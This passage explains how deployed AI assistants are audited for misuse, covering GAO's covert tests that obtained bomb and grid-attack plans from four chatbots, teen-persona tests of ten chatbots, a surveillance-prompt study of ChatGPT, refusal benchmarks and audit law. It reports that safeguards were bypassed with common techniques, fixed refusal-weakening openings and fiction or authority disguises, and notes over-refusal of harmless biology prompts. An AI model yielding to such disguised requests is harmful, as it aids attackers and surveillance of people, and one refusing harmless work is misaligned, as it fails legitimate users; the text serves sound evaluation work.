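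"Hundreds" is a count of the users OpenAI noticed, and it doesn't show what share they are of all users who asked. "Some" leaves unclear how many of the users it noticed got usable help. That number matters more because it would show how often the assistant and the screen both failed. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reads as though ChatGPT gave workable answers to the users generally, while The Decoder reports that only some of them got such answers.

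Misusers who run influence operations also exaggerate what they have done. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that Russian operatives had used mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In some of those reports, the operatives took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. Even with that number, a researcher who counted the activities described in the chats would have included some that never happened.

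Anthropic came closer to measuring a rate when it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered a fixed period and a defined group, and Anthropic reported the harmless results along with the worrying ones. But the search could include only accounts that Anthropic had linked to those institutions, and several researchers in its case studies had hidden their locations.

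To turn counts like these into rates, developers would have to publish how many accounts they screened, over what period, and how they found each case. For cases that came from outside tips, they could also publish what share the classifier had already flagged. That share would be a rough estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of misuse that outsiders discover.

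## Auditing a deployed assistant from outside: how three audits were done

A developer uses traffic, classifier scores and counts of banned accounts to estimate what a screen misses. An outside auditor has none of these records, but she can pose as a user, send misuse requests and read the replies. This tests the whole service at once, so when a request fails, she usually can't tell whether the assistant refused it or a request classifier blocked it first.

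Three audits from 2026 used very different methods. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four assistants. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN posed as teenagers to test ten chatbots. Two researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance.

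### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses which assistants and scenarios to test. Popular assistants are a natural choice because a misuser would probably start with them. The significance of a helpful answer depends on the scenario. Helping someone build a bomb contributes to serious harm whoever asks, but designing a network of security cameras may be part of somebody's job. Auditors who try out requests and keep the ones that work will also report more successes than auditors who fix their list in advance, just as benchmarks built from refused prompts give high refusal rates.

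She then chooses how to access the assistant. Most people use the consumer app or website, which includes whatever screening the developer applies there. A developer interface lets a program send requests directly to the model. She can then fix the model version and repeat each request many times, but the developer may filter these requests differently. The type of account can also matter, because a developer may apply different safeguards to free users, paying users and children.

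The number of requests a tester sends can change an audit's result more than any other choice. If each request independently has a 1% chance of getting usable help, a tester who sends 300 requests has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of getting it at least once. Readers therefore need to know how many requests the tester sent.

The auditor labels the responses using the methods described earlier and decides whether to count responses or conversations. If an assistant helped in three of 300 responses, all from one conversation, its compliance rate is 1% by response and 100% by conversation.

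A response can also appear to comply but be wrong, as some of the protein sequences in Quan and colleagues' study were, so the auditor has to check whether the content would work. She can't test bomb instructions by following them, so she relies on experts, outside records and partial tests.

Finally, she shows the results to the developer, who can point out errors and fix the weakness. GAO has long done this after covert tests of government bodies. Its investigators brief the tested body's officials on the results and suggest remedies if necessary, according to *Investigative Operations*, an older GAO testimony.

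### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO published its findings on 18 November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). GAO's internal experts helped pick two scenarios, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The scenarios were a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO took the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving an assistant the scenario they expected it to fail, but the assistants still weren't comparable because each faced only one scenario.

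The investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026, without the companies' knowledge. Every assistant declined some of their requests. The investigators then used common techniques to bypass safeguards, and each assistant supplied usable information in under 12 hours. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO did not disclose which company's assistant produced which plan, and it withheld the prompts so that nobody could repeat the tests.

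The tests set off at least one safeguard besides refusals. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether these were safety measures or errors. A late suspension may stop the next attempt, but the user already has the answers. The delay also shows a limit of testing from outside, since a developer may have noticed an account and passed it to a reviewer without doing anything the account's owner could see.

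GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable". It changed some of its checks for safety reasons, did not test every instruction, and did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

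The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some errors but the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". However, Homeland Security News Wire reports that only the bomb plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date was probably in one of them. Walsh's remark seems to fit the technical instructions better than the plans as a whole.

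#### The developers' objections

OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions to the plans from the investigators' own knowledge and outside research. The objection has some force, because MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators did draw on both when they assembled the plans. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack. That reply addresses whether ChatGPT helped, but not how much of the plan a less experienced person would have obtained.

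Anthropic also asked whether the assistants offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms had turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Its tests measured how long the work took with an assistant, but checking the "weeks or months" would have required a second group of investigators working on the same scenarios without one.

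According to MeriTalk, GAO accepted Anthropic's other criticisms, agreeing that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons among platforms. Each assistant was tested once, and a single success is compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate above 5%. Pooling the four successful tests raises that lower bound to about 47% for skilled testers, because the chance of four successes in a row at that rate is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the assistants and scenarios are interchangeable, and it does not apply to inexperienced users.

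SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts GAO used carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's result for Grok may therefore not apply to free accounts, although a person planning an attack could also buy a paid account.

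All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), and Google also said that GAO had used earlier models. The consumer versions available that spring were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Because these products change so often, an audit describes past versions by the time it appears. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A developer needs the prompts to do that, even if the public should not have them.

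#### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. If the three came from those 325, the failure rate was under 1%. GAO still got usable information from ChatGPT, which is consistent with a low failure rate because a person planning an attack needs only the few responses that get through.

Walsh told FedScoop about a similar breakdown. One company, unnamed in the article, reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful (deflections). A benign answer can still supply part of a plan, so labelling each response separately may understate what the tester gained.

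OpenAI then replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The new model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. OpenAI ran and judged this comparison, and GAO did not independently verify it.

The replay also favours the newer model. An assistant's answers vary, so the old model might have refused some of those three requests on a second attempt. Replaying them several times on both models would show how much of the change came from the new one. The investigators had also worked out how to get past the old model. Someone facing the new one would change the wording after a refusal, which a replay of stored requests can't do.

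### Ten chatbots and a teenage tester

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN began testing on 5 November 2025 and published their results in March 2026. Their testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland and signalled an interest in violence (Taipei Times, 2026). The researchers wrote 18 scenarios to reflect real kinds of attack in the US and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

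The audit covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The analysis included 720 responses, an average of four for each pairing of chatbot and scenario. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted the tester in more than half of their responses, for example by advising on places to target or weapons to use. Claude and My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude also reliably discouraged the tester.

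The researchers thus distinguished refusing from discouraging, a distinction missing from the three-way scheme of refusal, deflection and compliance. It matters less when screening for misuse than when responding to a child in distress, whom a bare refusal may not help.

What counts as assistance also depends on the scenario and the tester's supposed age. Security Management reports that DeepSeek ended one conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The user had signalled an interest in committing violence, though a hunter might find the same words friendly.

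The cut-off of one half deserves some caution. If the 720 responses were spread evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the four responses to a scenario always came out the same way, the effective sample would be 18 and the margin about 23 points. A chatbot that assisted in nearly all of its responses is clearly above the cut-off, but one at 55% might fall below it if the researchers repeated the test.

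Headlines can also omit the cut-off. Someone who read only the title of SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) might conclude that the other two never helped, but a chatbot that usually refuses may still help sometimes.

The Center called the chatbots a "powerful accelerant for harm", but the share of responses that assisted does not show whether chatbots accelerate harm. Showing that would require comparing them with ordinary search, which GAO also did not do.

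### ChatGPT and surveillance

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) studied surveillance, a less obvious kind of misuse. They wrote 110 prompts in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and inferring private facts from public data. They sent each prompt to ChatGPT's public website in a new, logged-out session to get the responses a first-time visitor would get. The website did not disclose the model version or its settings, so they could report only the dates of their tests, from 2 March to 17 May 2026.

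Half of the prompts, 55 in all, were direct requests in plain language. ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of them (60.0%) at the first attempt. The researchers resent the other 22 with a short fixed opening that earlier work had used to weaken refusals, and 8 succeeded, which raised the total to 41 (74.5%). Part of that gain may come from asking twice, since the researchers did not also resend the failed prompts without the opening.

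The other 55 prompts disguised the request in ways known from earlier research, such as fiction or a claim of authority, and all began with the same opening. ChatGPT helped with 40 of them, or 72.7%. Hussain and Vincent conclude that the disguises increased compliance, but the evidence is weak. The two sets contain different requests, so the disguised prompts may have requested things that ChatGPT was more willing to provide. Even if the requests were comparable, a gap like that between 33 and 40 prompts would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

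The percentages also depend on how the researchers built the prompts. They piloted 20 prompts on ChatGPT, adjusted the prompts' style in response, and kept the disguises that had worked. They warn that their set was not designed to estimate how often ChatGPT complies with a representative sample of requests. The range of surveillance requests has no natural limits, so the percentages apply only to the prompts in the set.

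Some of the prompts are not clearly misuse requests either, because Hussain and Vincent deliberately included tasks that could be ordinary technical work, such as a facial recognition system for many cameras. ChatGPT answered 85.7% of the direct prompts about infrastructure but only 36.4% of those about disinformation and censorship. One would expect this difference if ChatGPT judged requests by how harmful they sound, although each figure covers only a handful of prompts. A developer could reasonably defend some of the infrastructure answers, but others are much harder to defend because the prompts specified covert monitoring or political targets.

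#### How people and programs labelled the responses

One person labelled all 110 responses, recording whether each one gave substantive help, mentioned legal or ethical concerns, suggested a lawful or more private alternative, or combined a stated refusal with harmful material. A response that declined the main request and offered only general information did not count as substantive help. ChatGPT answered 40 of the disguised prompts, and 35 of those answers neither mentioned policy nor suggested an alternative.

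The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 label the same responses. When told that a refusal followed by real help still counts as compliance, Claude matched the person's labels on 95.5% of the responses and GPT-5 on 92.7%. Without that instruction, agreement was 93.6% for Claude and 84.5% for GPT-5, whose disagreements rose from 8 responses to 17. Calculated from the published counts, Claude's kappa is about 0.90 with the instruction and 0.85 without it.

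The agreement is good, but with only one human labeller, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The researchers added GPT-5 because Claude had also drafted some of the prompts. In most of Claude's disagreements with the person, Claude counted content as help that the person had dismissed as minimal or generalised.

Hussain and Vincent also ran two automated classifiers that researchers commonly use to score harmful responses.

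| Measure | Direct prompts, first attempt | Disguised prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: substantive help | 60.0% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| HarmBench classifier: requested behaviour present | 57.4% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| StrongREJECT: average score out of 100 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |

The HarmBench classifier gives a yes or no answer, so its percentages can be compared with the human ones. Its figures match 67 of 109 responses, which suggests that one direct response went unscored. StrongREJECT grades how specific and convincing a response is, so its average is not a compliance rate. An average of 38 could mean that ChatGPT gave excellent help a little over a third of the time or mediocre help every time. Much of the difference among the three numbers comes from what they measure, so reading them all as success rates would overstate how much the measures disagree.

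Both classifiers ranked the categories much as the person did, with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance at the top and disinformation at the bottom. Four responses stated a refusal but included code that implemented a narrower or safer version of what the prompt had asked for. HarmBench labelled all four as not harmful, and StrongREJECT scored them between 0.003 and 0.25 on its scale of 0 to 1. The classifiers were right that ChatGPT had not fully complied, but Hussain and Vincent still considered the narrower versions harmful.

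### Sampling, labelling and verification compared

| | GAO | Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Hussain and Vincent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Four, one test each | Ten | ChatGPT only |
| Requests | Two scenarios | 18 scenarios, 720 responses | 110 prompts in seven categories |
| Apparent user | Ordinary user with a paid US account | 13-year-old boy | Logged-out visitor |
| Persistence | Until usable information appeared, under 12 hours | About four responses per scenario and chatbot | One attempt, plus one retry for failed direct prompts |
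| What counted as success | Information usable in an attack | A response that assisted the user | A response with substantive help |
| Check on the content | Experts, research and site visits | Researchers' judgement of the responses | One person's reading, compared with four automated labellers |

Claude's results show how much these choices matter. In the Center's tests it refused most of the time and was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the user. In GAO's test it supplied usable information, as did the other three chatbots. The tests were months apart, so the versions may have differed. But the methods differed too, because the Center's teenage testers signalled their interest in violence, while GAO's investigators had hours to find wording that worked. An assistant that responds well to a child who is open about violence can still help an adult who hides the aim and keeps trying.

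None of the audits drew its requests at random from real misuse, because only developers have access to that traffic. The Center came closest to realism by modelling its scenarios on real attacks. It also gave every chatbot the same scenarios, which makes its comparison between chatbots the most useful of the three. GAO reasonably didn't try to estimate a rate, since it wanted to know whether the plans could be produced at all. Hussain and Vincent wanted to describe the kinds of help ChatGPT gives, so their percentages should carry less weight than their examples.

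GAO verified the content most thoroughly but had by far the smallest sample, because interviewing experts and visiting sites takes too long to do for 720 responses. An auditor with a larger set could label every response and send a random subset of the compliant ones to experts. If experts checked 20 of the 73 responses in which ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance help and found 15 usable, the share of usable responses would probably lie between about 53% and 89%. That range is wide, but it would replace the assumption that every answer labelled as help would work.

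## What an audit result does and does not establish

Readers draw different conclusions from audits like these, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another. The table lists five common conclusions and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can fail | One case, with the full conversation, its date and a check that the content would work | A response that only looks like help |
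| It fails often | A defined population of requests and a random sample from it | Prompts that the auditor kept because they worked |
| Assistant A is safer than assistant B | The same requests to both, at about the same time, and enough of them | Different scenarios, or only a handful |
| The safeguard works | No failures, or very few, in many tries of each kind of request, including tries by people who adapt | A clean result on one kind of request |
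| Real users are getting help to do harm | Live traffic, and a comparison with what they could find elsewhere | Any number of tests by auditors |

One verified failure shows that an assistant can fail, regardless of how many attempts came before it or how the auditor chose her prompts. The bomb plan GAO obtained is good evidence of this kind because an expert checked it. The auditor should keep the whole conversation, since without it nobody can judge objections like OpenAI's claim that the investigators supplied part of the plans themselves.

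To estimate how often misuse requests succeed, an auditor needs to sample at random from a list of possible requests. Suppose she combines 50 tasks, ten wordings and four languages into 2,000 requests, sends a random 100, and gets usable help with 18. The failure rate on her list is probably between 12% and 27%.

The overall rate at which an assistant helps with misuse requests in an audit depends on the mix of requests the auditor chose. Suppose the assistant helps with 5% of plainly worded misuse requests and 50% of disguised ones. If half of the auditor's list is disguised, the overall rate is 27.5%. If only one in ten real misuse requests is disguised, the rate among real requests is 9.5%. The auditor doesn't know the real mix, so she should publish the two rates separately and let others weight them. The developer doesn't know the mix exactly either, because disguised requests are underrepresented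 in the misuse her classifier catches.

Audits alone can't show that real users are getting help to do harm, since every request in them comes from a tester. That requires finding real misuse requests in live traffic and checking whether the answers were usable. Showing that the assistant made a difference would also require the controlled comparison that GAO's tests lacked, and such trials have to be large. If 12 of 20 people with the assistant completed a task and 8 of 20 with only a search engine did, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +50.

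### No failures in 300 tries

If an auditor sends 300 misuse requests and the assistant helps with none, the failure rate for that kind of request is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 1%, someone who can keep asking could still eventually get help.

The bound covers only requests like the ones the auditor sent. If all 300 requests were blunt and in English, it doesn't apply to indirect requests or to requests in Igbo. In Karne's tests, Gemma answered under 2% of requests worded bluntly and more than half of the same requests worded indirectly.

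The rule also assumes that the classifier's chance of failure stays the same from one try to the next. A tester who adapts rewords her request after each refusal, so her chance of success changes as she learns, and she can reuse any wording that works. To measure this threat, an auditor has to count testers instead of requests. If ten skilled testers each spend a day on the assistant and all fail, the share of such testers who would succeed could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

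An audit can find zero failures because its test was weak. The auditor can check this by sending the audit's 300 requests to a model without safeguards. If that model gives no usable help either, the requests were too hard or too vague to reveal a failure, and the result is not evidence that the safeguard works.

Benchmarks have the same limits as audits, and some of their makers list them. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate tests only the hazards in its written standard, using artificial single prompts and no sustained conversations. MLCommons adds that a good grade means a system has lower risk than a reference group of available models, not that it is free of risk.

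### Comparing two assistants

Suppose an auditor tries 18 scenarios on two assistants. Assistant A helps in 10 of them (56%) and assistant B in 14 (78%), a difference of 22 points. If *p* is each assistant's share and *n* is the number of scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ).

Here the square root is 0.153, so the interval runs from about −8 to +52 points. The data are compatible with B helping much more often or being slightly safer.

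This formula treats the two sets of scenarios as unrelated. Because both assistants faced the same 18, the auditor can compare them scenario by scenario, which usually gives a more precise answer. Only the scenarios where the assistants differ are informative. In the clearest possible case, B helped in all ten scenarios where A did and in four more. If the assistants were equally safe, each of those four would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight, so even this case is weak evidence. If B alone helped in six scenarios and A alone in two, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time.

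Testing more scenarios makes the comparison more precise. With 20 and 28 of 36, the same two percentages, the first formula gives an interval from about 1 to 43 points, which just excludes zero. If the true difference were smaller, say 50% against 60%, an auditor would need nearly 400 scenarios per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An audit of ten assistants also involves 45 possible pairs, and about two of them would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all ten assistants were equally safe.

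A ranking may also leave out some assistants. MLCommons lets companies prohibit the benchmarking of their systems or ask it to omit the results, and one set of MLCommons results lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as missing for these reasons. Readers can't infer that the missing models would have done badly, but the other models' ranks depend on which companies agreed to take part.

### Why repeated answers count for less

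Auditors often send each scenario several times because an assistant's answers vary. The repeats help measure how often a particular request succeeds, but they add much less to an estimate of how often the assistant fails across scenarios, because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If the auditor collects N responses, m for each scenario, the effective size is

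N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the answers to one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). The Center for Countering Digital Hate collected about 72 responses per chatbot, four for each of 18 scenarios. If ρ were 0.5, those 72 would carry as much information as 29 independent responses, and the margin of error on a rate near 50% would be 18 points. Sending each scenario 40 times instead of four would produce 720 responses but raise the effective size only to 35. Eighteen new scenarios, each sent four times, would raise it to 58.

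The uncertainty in an audit result can depend heavily on which answers are treated as independent. *RefusalBench* compares how 19 models responded in May 2026 to the same biology research prompts. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's interface as for the others. The 95% interval for that figure ran from 15 to 30 when the analysis allowed for similarity between answers to the same prompt, and from 6 to 78 when it allowed instead for similarity between answers from the same model. The wider interval is the better guide to how another company's next model might compare, because the study has thousands of answers but only 19 models.

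### What an outside tester cannot see

An outside tester records a failure when an assistant answers a misuse request, even if a classifier silently flagged the request for review and the developer did detect the user. If she kept her accounts open for a few weeks, she would see a late suspension like the one in GAO's tests, but not a flag that led to no action.

The way auditors use accounts can keep a safeguard from triggering. Hussain and Vincent sent each surveillance prompt from a new logged-out session, so a rule requiring several flags on one account could never have acted against them. A misuser who stays logged in for months might face such a rule.

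An outside tester can tell which layer refused a request only if the developer's interface returns a reason. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same code, which attributed them to safety policy. *RefusalBench* therefore links the high refusal rate to the route used to access the models rather than to the models themselves. The same model may behave differently when another company offers it with different filters.

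Developers can change the model, the classifier or its threshold during an audit. To check for this, the auditor can repeat some of the first day's requests on the last day. A large shift in the results suggests an update, but a small shift could be chance, and a threshold change might not affect any of the repeated requests.

False alarms among ordinary users are the hardest part for an outside auditor to see. An auditor who sends only misuse requests will give the best score to an assistant that refuses everything. *RefusalBench* also tested harmless biology prompts, and found nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous ones. According to its leaderboard, they refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless prompts. The leaderboard ranks models by the share of dangerous prompts they refuse minus the share of harmless ones they refuse. That difference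 is at least 92 points for Grok and at most 9 for Kimi.

This test has only 15 dangerous prompts. If each counts as an independent test, a model that refused all 15 could still answer up to 18% of such requests. The harmless prompts are also the researchers' own, so they show which models overreact to biology but not how many real biologists each company turns away.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

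Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the newest public comparison of refusals, its Safety Index, on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public benchmarks (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the fifth is its own test of whether refusals hold under common techniques for getting past them.

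The index rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. For example, the data company Scale AI built FORTRESS from more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to get harmful help, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Panels of language models grade the responses against criteria written for each prompt.

Artificial Analysis combines the rate of refusing harmful requests and the rate of answering harmless ones in a mean that gives refusals more weight. Any such score hides the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals had two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7. A model that refused 86% and answered 94% would get the same score but let through seven times as many harmful requests. A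 developer worried about weapons and a company that wants a helpful office assistant should look at the two rates separately.

The grading method also affects the score. In a released sample of data for OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark by Cui and colleagues, responses are classified as refusals or non-refusals by checking for stock phrases. In Quan and colleagues' test, that method missed more than two in five refusals. Rates from two versions of the same benchmark can therefore differ because of the grader alone.

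Artificial Analysis chose to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. These choices make the labels more reliable, but they also remove many of the requests that experts and attackers word the same way, which are the ones a misuse screen is most likely to get wrong.

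The index is meant to simulate a motivated misuser. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters the developers apply. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without a safety classifier. This difference is reasonable for the index's purpose, because a misuser who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. But it is misleading for a business that plans to put an open model behind a guard, because the index compares that model alone with complete services.

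Artificial Analysis reports refusals by the model separately from refusals by the interface. This breakdown is more informative than a total, but it can't show how often the model would have refused without the interface. Suppose an interface blocks 70 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30 and answers 10. The service refused 90%. Without the interface, the model might have refused anywhere from 20% to 90%, because it never received the 70 blocked requests.

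The index isn't entirely separate from the companies that make models. NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the list of risks that Artificial Analysis built into it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), and NVIDIA publishes open models. This isn't evidence that the scores are biased, but the choice of risks affects which models do well, and companies with an interest in the result helped choose them.

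### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send requests and read replies learn too little for a rigorous audit. With access to the model's weights and activations, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its outputs, and fine-tune it to see what it could do without its safeguards. For example, Zhao and colleagues needed access to activations to discover that models represent harm and refusal separately.

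An auditor needs the developer's records at least as much as the weights to judge a misuse screen. Suppose she sends 200 misuse requests to an assistant behind a request classifier, then gets more information in stages.

| What she can see | Result | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 190 declined, 10 answered | The service failed on 5% of her requests |
| Logs of each layer | The classifier blocked 120 and the assistant refused 70 | Which layer declined each request |
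| Silent flags | The classifier flagged 6 of the 10 answered requests for review | Four requests got through unnoticed |
| Same requests with the classifier off | The assistant answers 40 | The classifier blocked 30 of the 40 requests that needed it |

The classifier's recall on answered requests is 75% if only blocks count, and 90% if silent flags count too. The replies alone are not enough to work out either figure. Both are rough estimates. The 75% comes from 30 out of 40 requests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%.

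OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5 collectively had access to the normal interface with its filters, the interface with filters off, and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Comparing all three versions would separate what the filters stop, what the model refuses by itself, and what it is able to do. But the institute lists the highest level of access that any tester received, so it is possible that no single tester had all three. Testing before release also can't show what happens in live traffic.

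With classifier scores, the auditor can see whether the four missed requests fell just short of the threshold or scored near zero. A lower threshold would catch those that fell just short, but those near zero would require retraining. She also needs to know the threshold, to confirm that her test used the same setting users face, and the share of ordinary traffic that scores above it, to estimate how many false flags the screen produces.

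A sample of unflagged traffic is the only one of these records that could reveal kinds of misuse nobody thought to test. A small random sample will rarely contain any misuse, so the auditor should choose part of the sample herself, for example by ranking unflagged messages with a detector that the developer did not build. If the developer picks the sample, she can't rule out that it omits misuse the classifier missed.

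Outside testing still has two advantages that deeper access can weaken. An outsider doesn't need the developer's permission, so the developer can't choose her, limit her time or delay her results, though it can close her accounts. She also tests the product that people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such tests give concrete evidence about a particular system, work on any kind of model, and are easy to repeat. But a deployed assistant's behaviour can depend on the account, the country and the version, and a developer who recognises an auditor can treat her differently, so the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice.

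The two kinds of audit therefore work best when they cover the same requests. An outside team can send prompts from ordinary accounts without notice, then give the developer the account names and ask for the logs. An independent evaluator inside the company can check that the logs are complete.

### What access the rules give auditors

In the European Union, a public authority can now legally demand most of this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

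The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request interface access, internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the provider must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

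The list doesn't mention users' conversations, classifier scores or thresholds. An evaluator could probably get the scores and thresholds through the hosting infrastructure or an information request. Access to unflagged conversations is less certain, because they are records of people rather than parts of the model.

The regulation also allows the Commission to make a provider stop logging the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise them and treat them differently. But misuse safeguards that review an account's history may not work without a log, so an evaluator who wants to test them has to leave logging on.

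The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months, and a provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn the outcome of an evaluation without seeing the evidence.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), by contrast, requires each large developer of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting no earlier than 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

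Auditing whether a developer follows its own framework is narrower than testing whether its safeguards work. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, their mitigation and the developer's internal governance. If the developer commits in its framework to a misuse screen with a stated recall, an auditor can ask for the evidence behind that number. A developer that commits only to maintaining appropriate safeguards might pass the audit without anybody measuring recall.

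According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

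Outsiders will see less than the auditor. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Act doesn't explicitly entitle any state body to the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five more years. A redacted report could omit the thresholds and error rates for good security reasons, leaving readers with the auditor's conclusion and no way to check it.

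Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised more than these laws require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow changes to a classifier between releases, which an annual audit cannot do. How much they could establish about misuse depends on whether they may choose their own samples of unflagged traffic, run the assistant with its classifiers off, and publish recall and false positive rates that the company would prefer to keep private.
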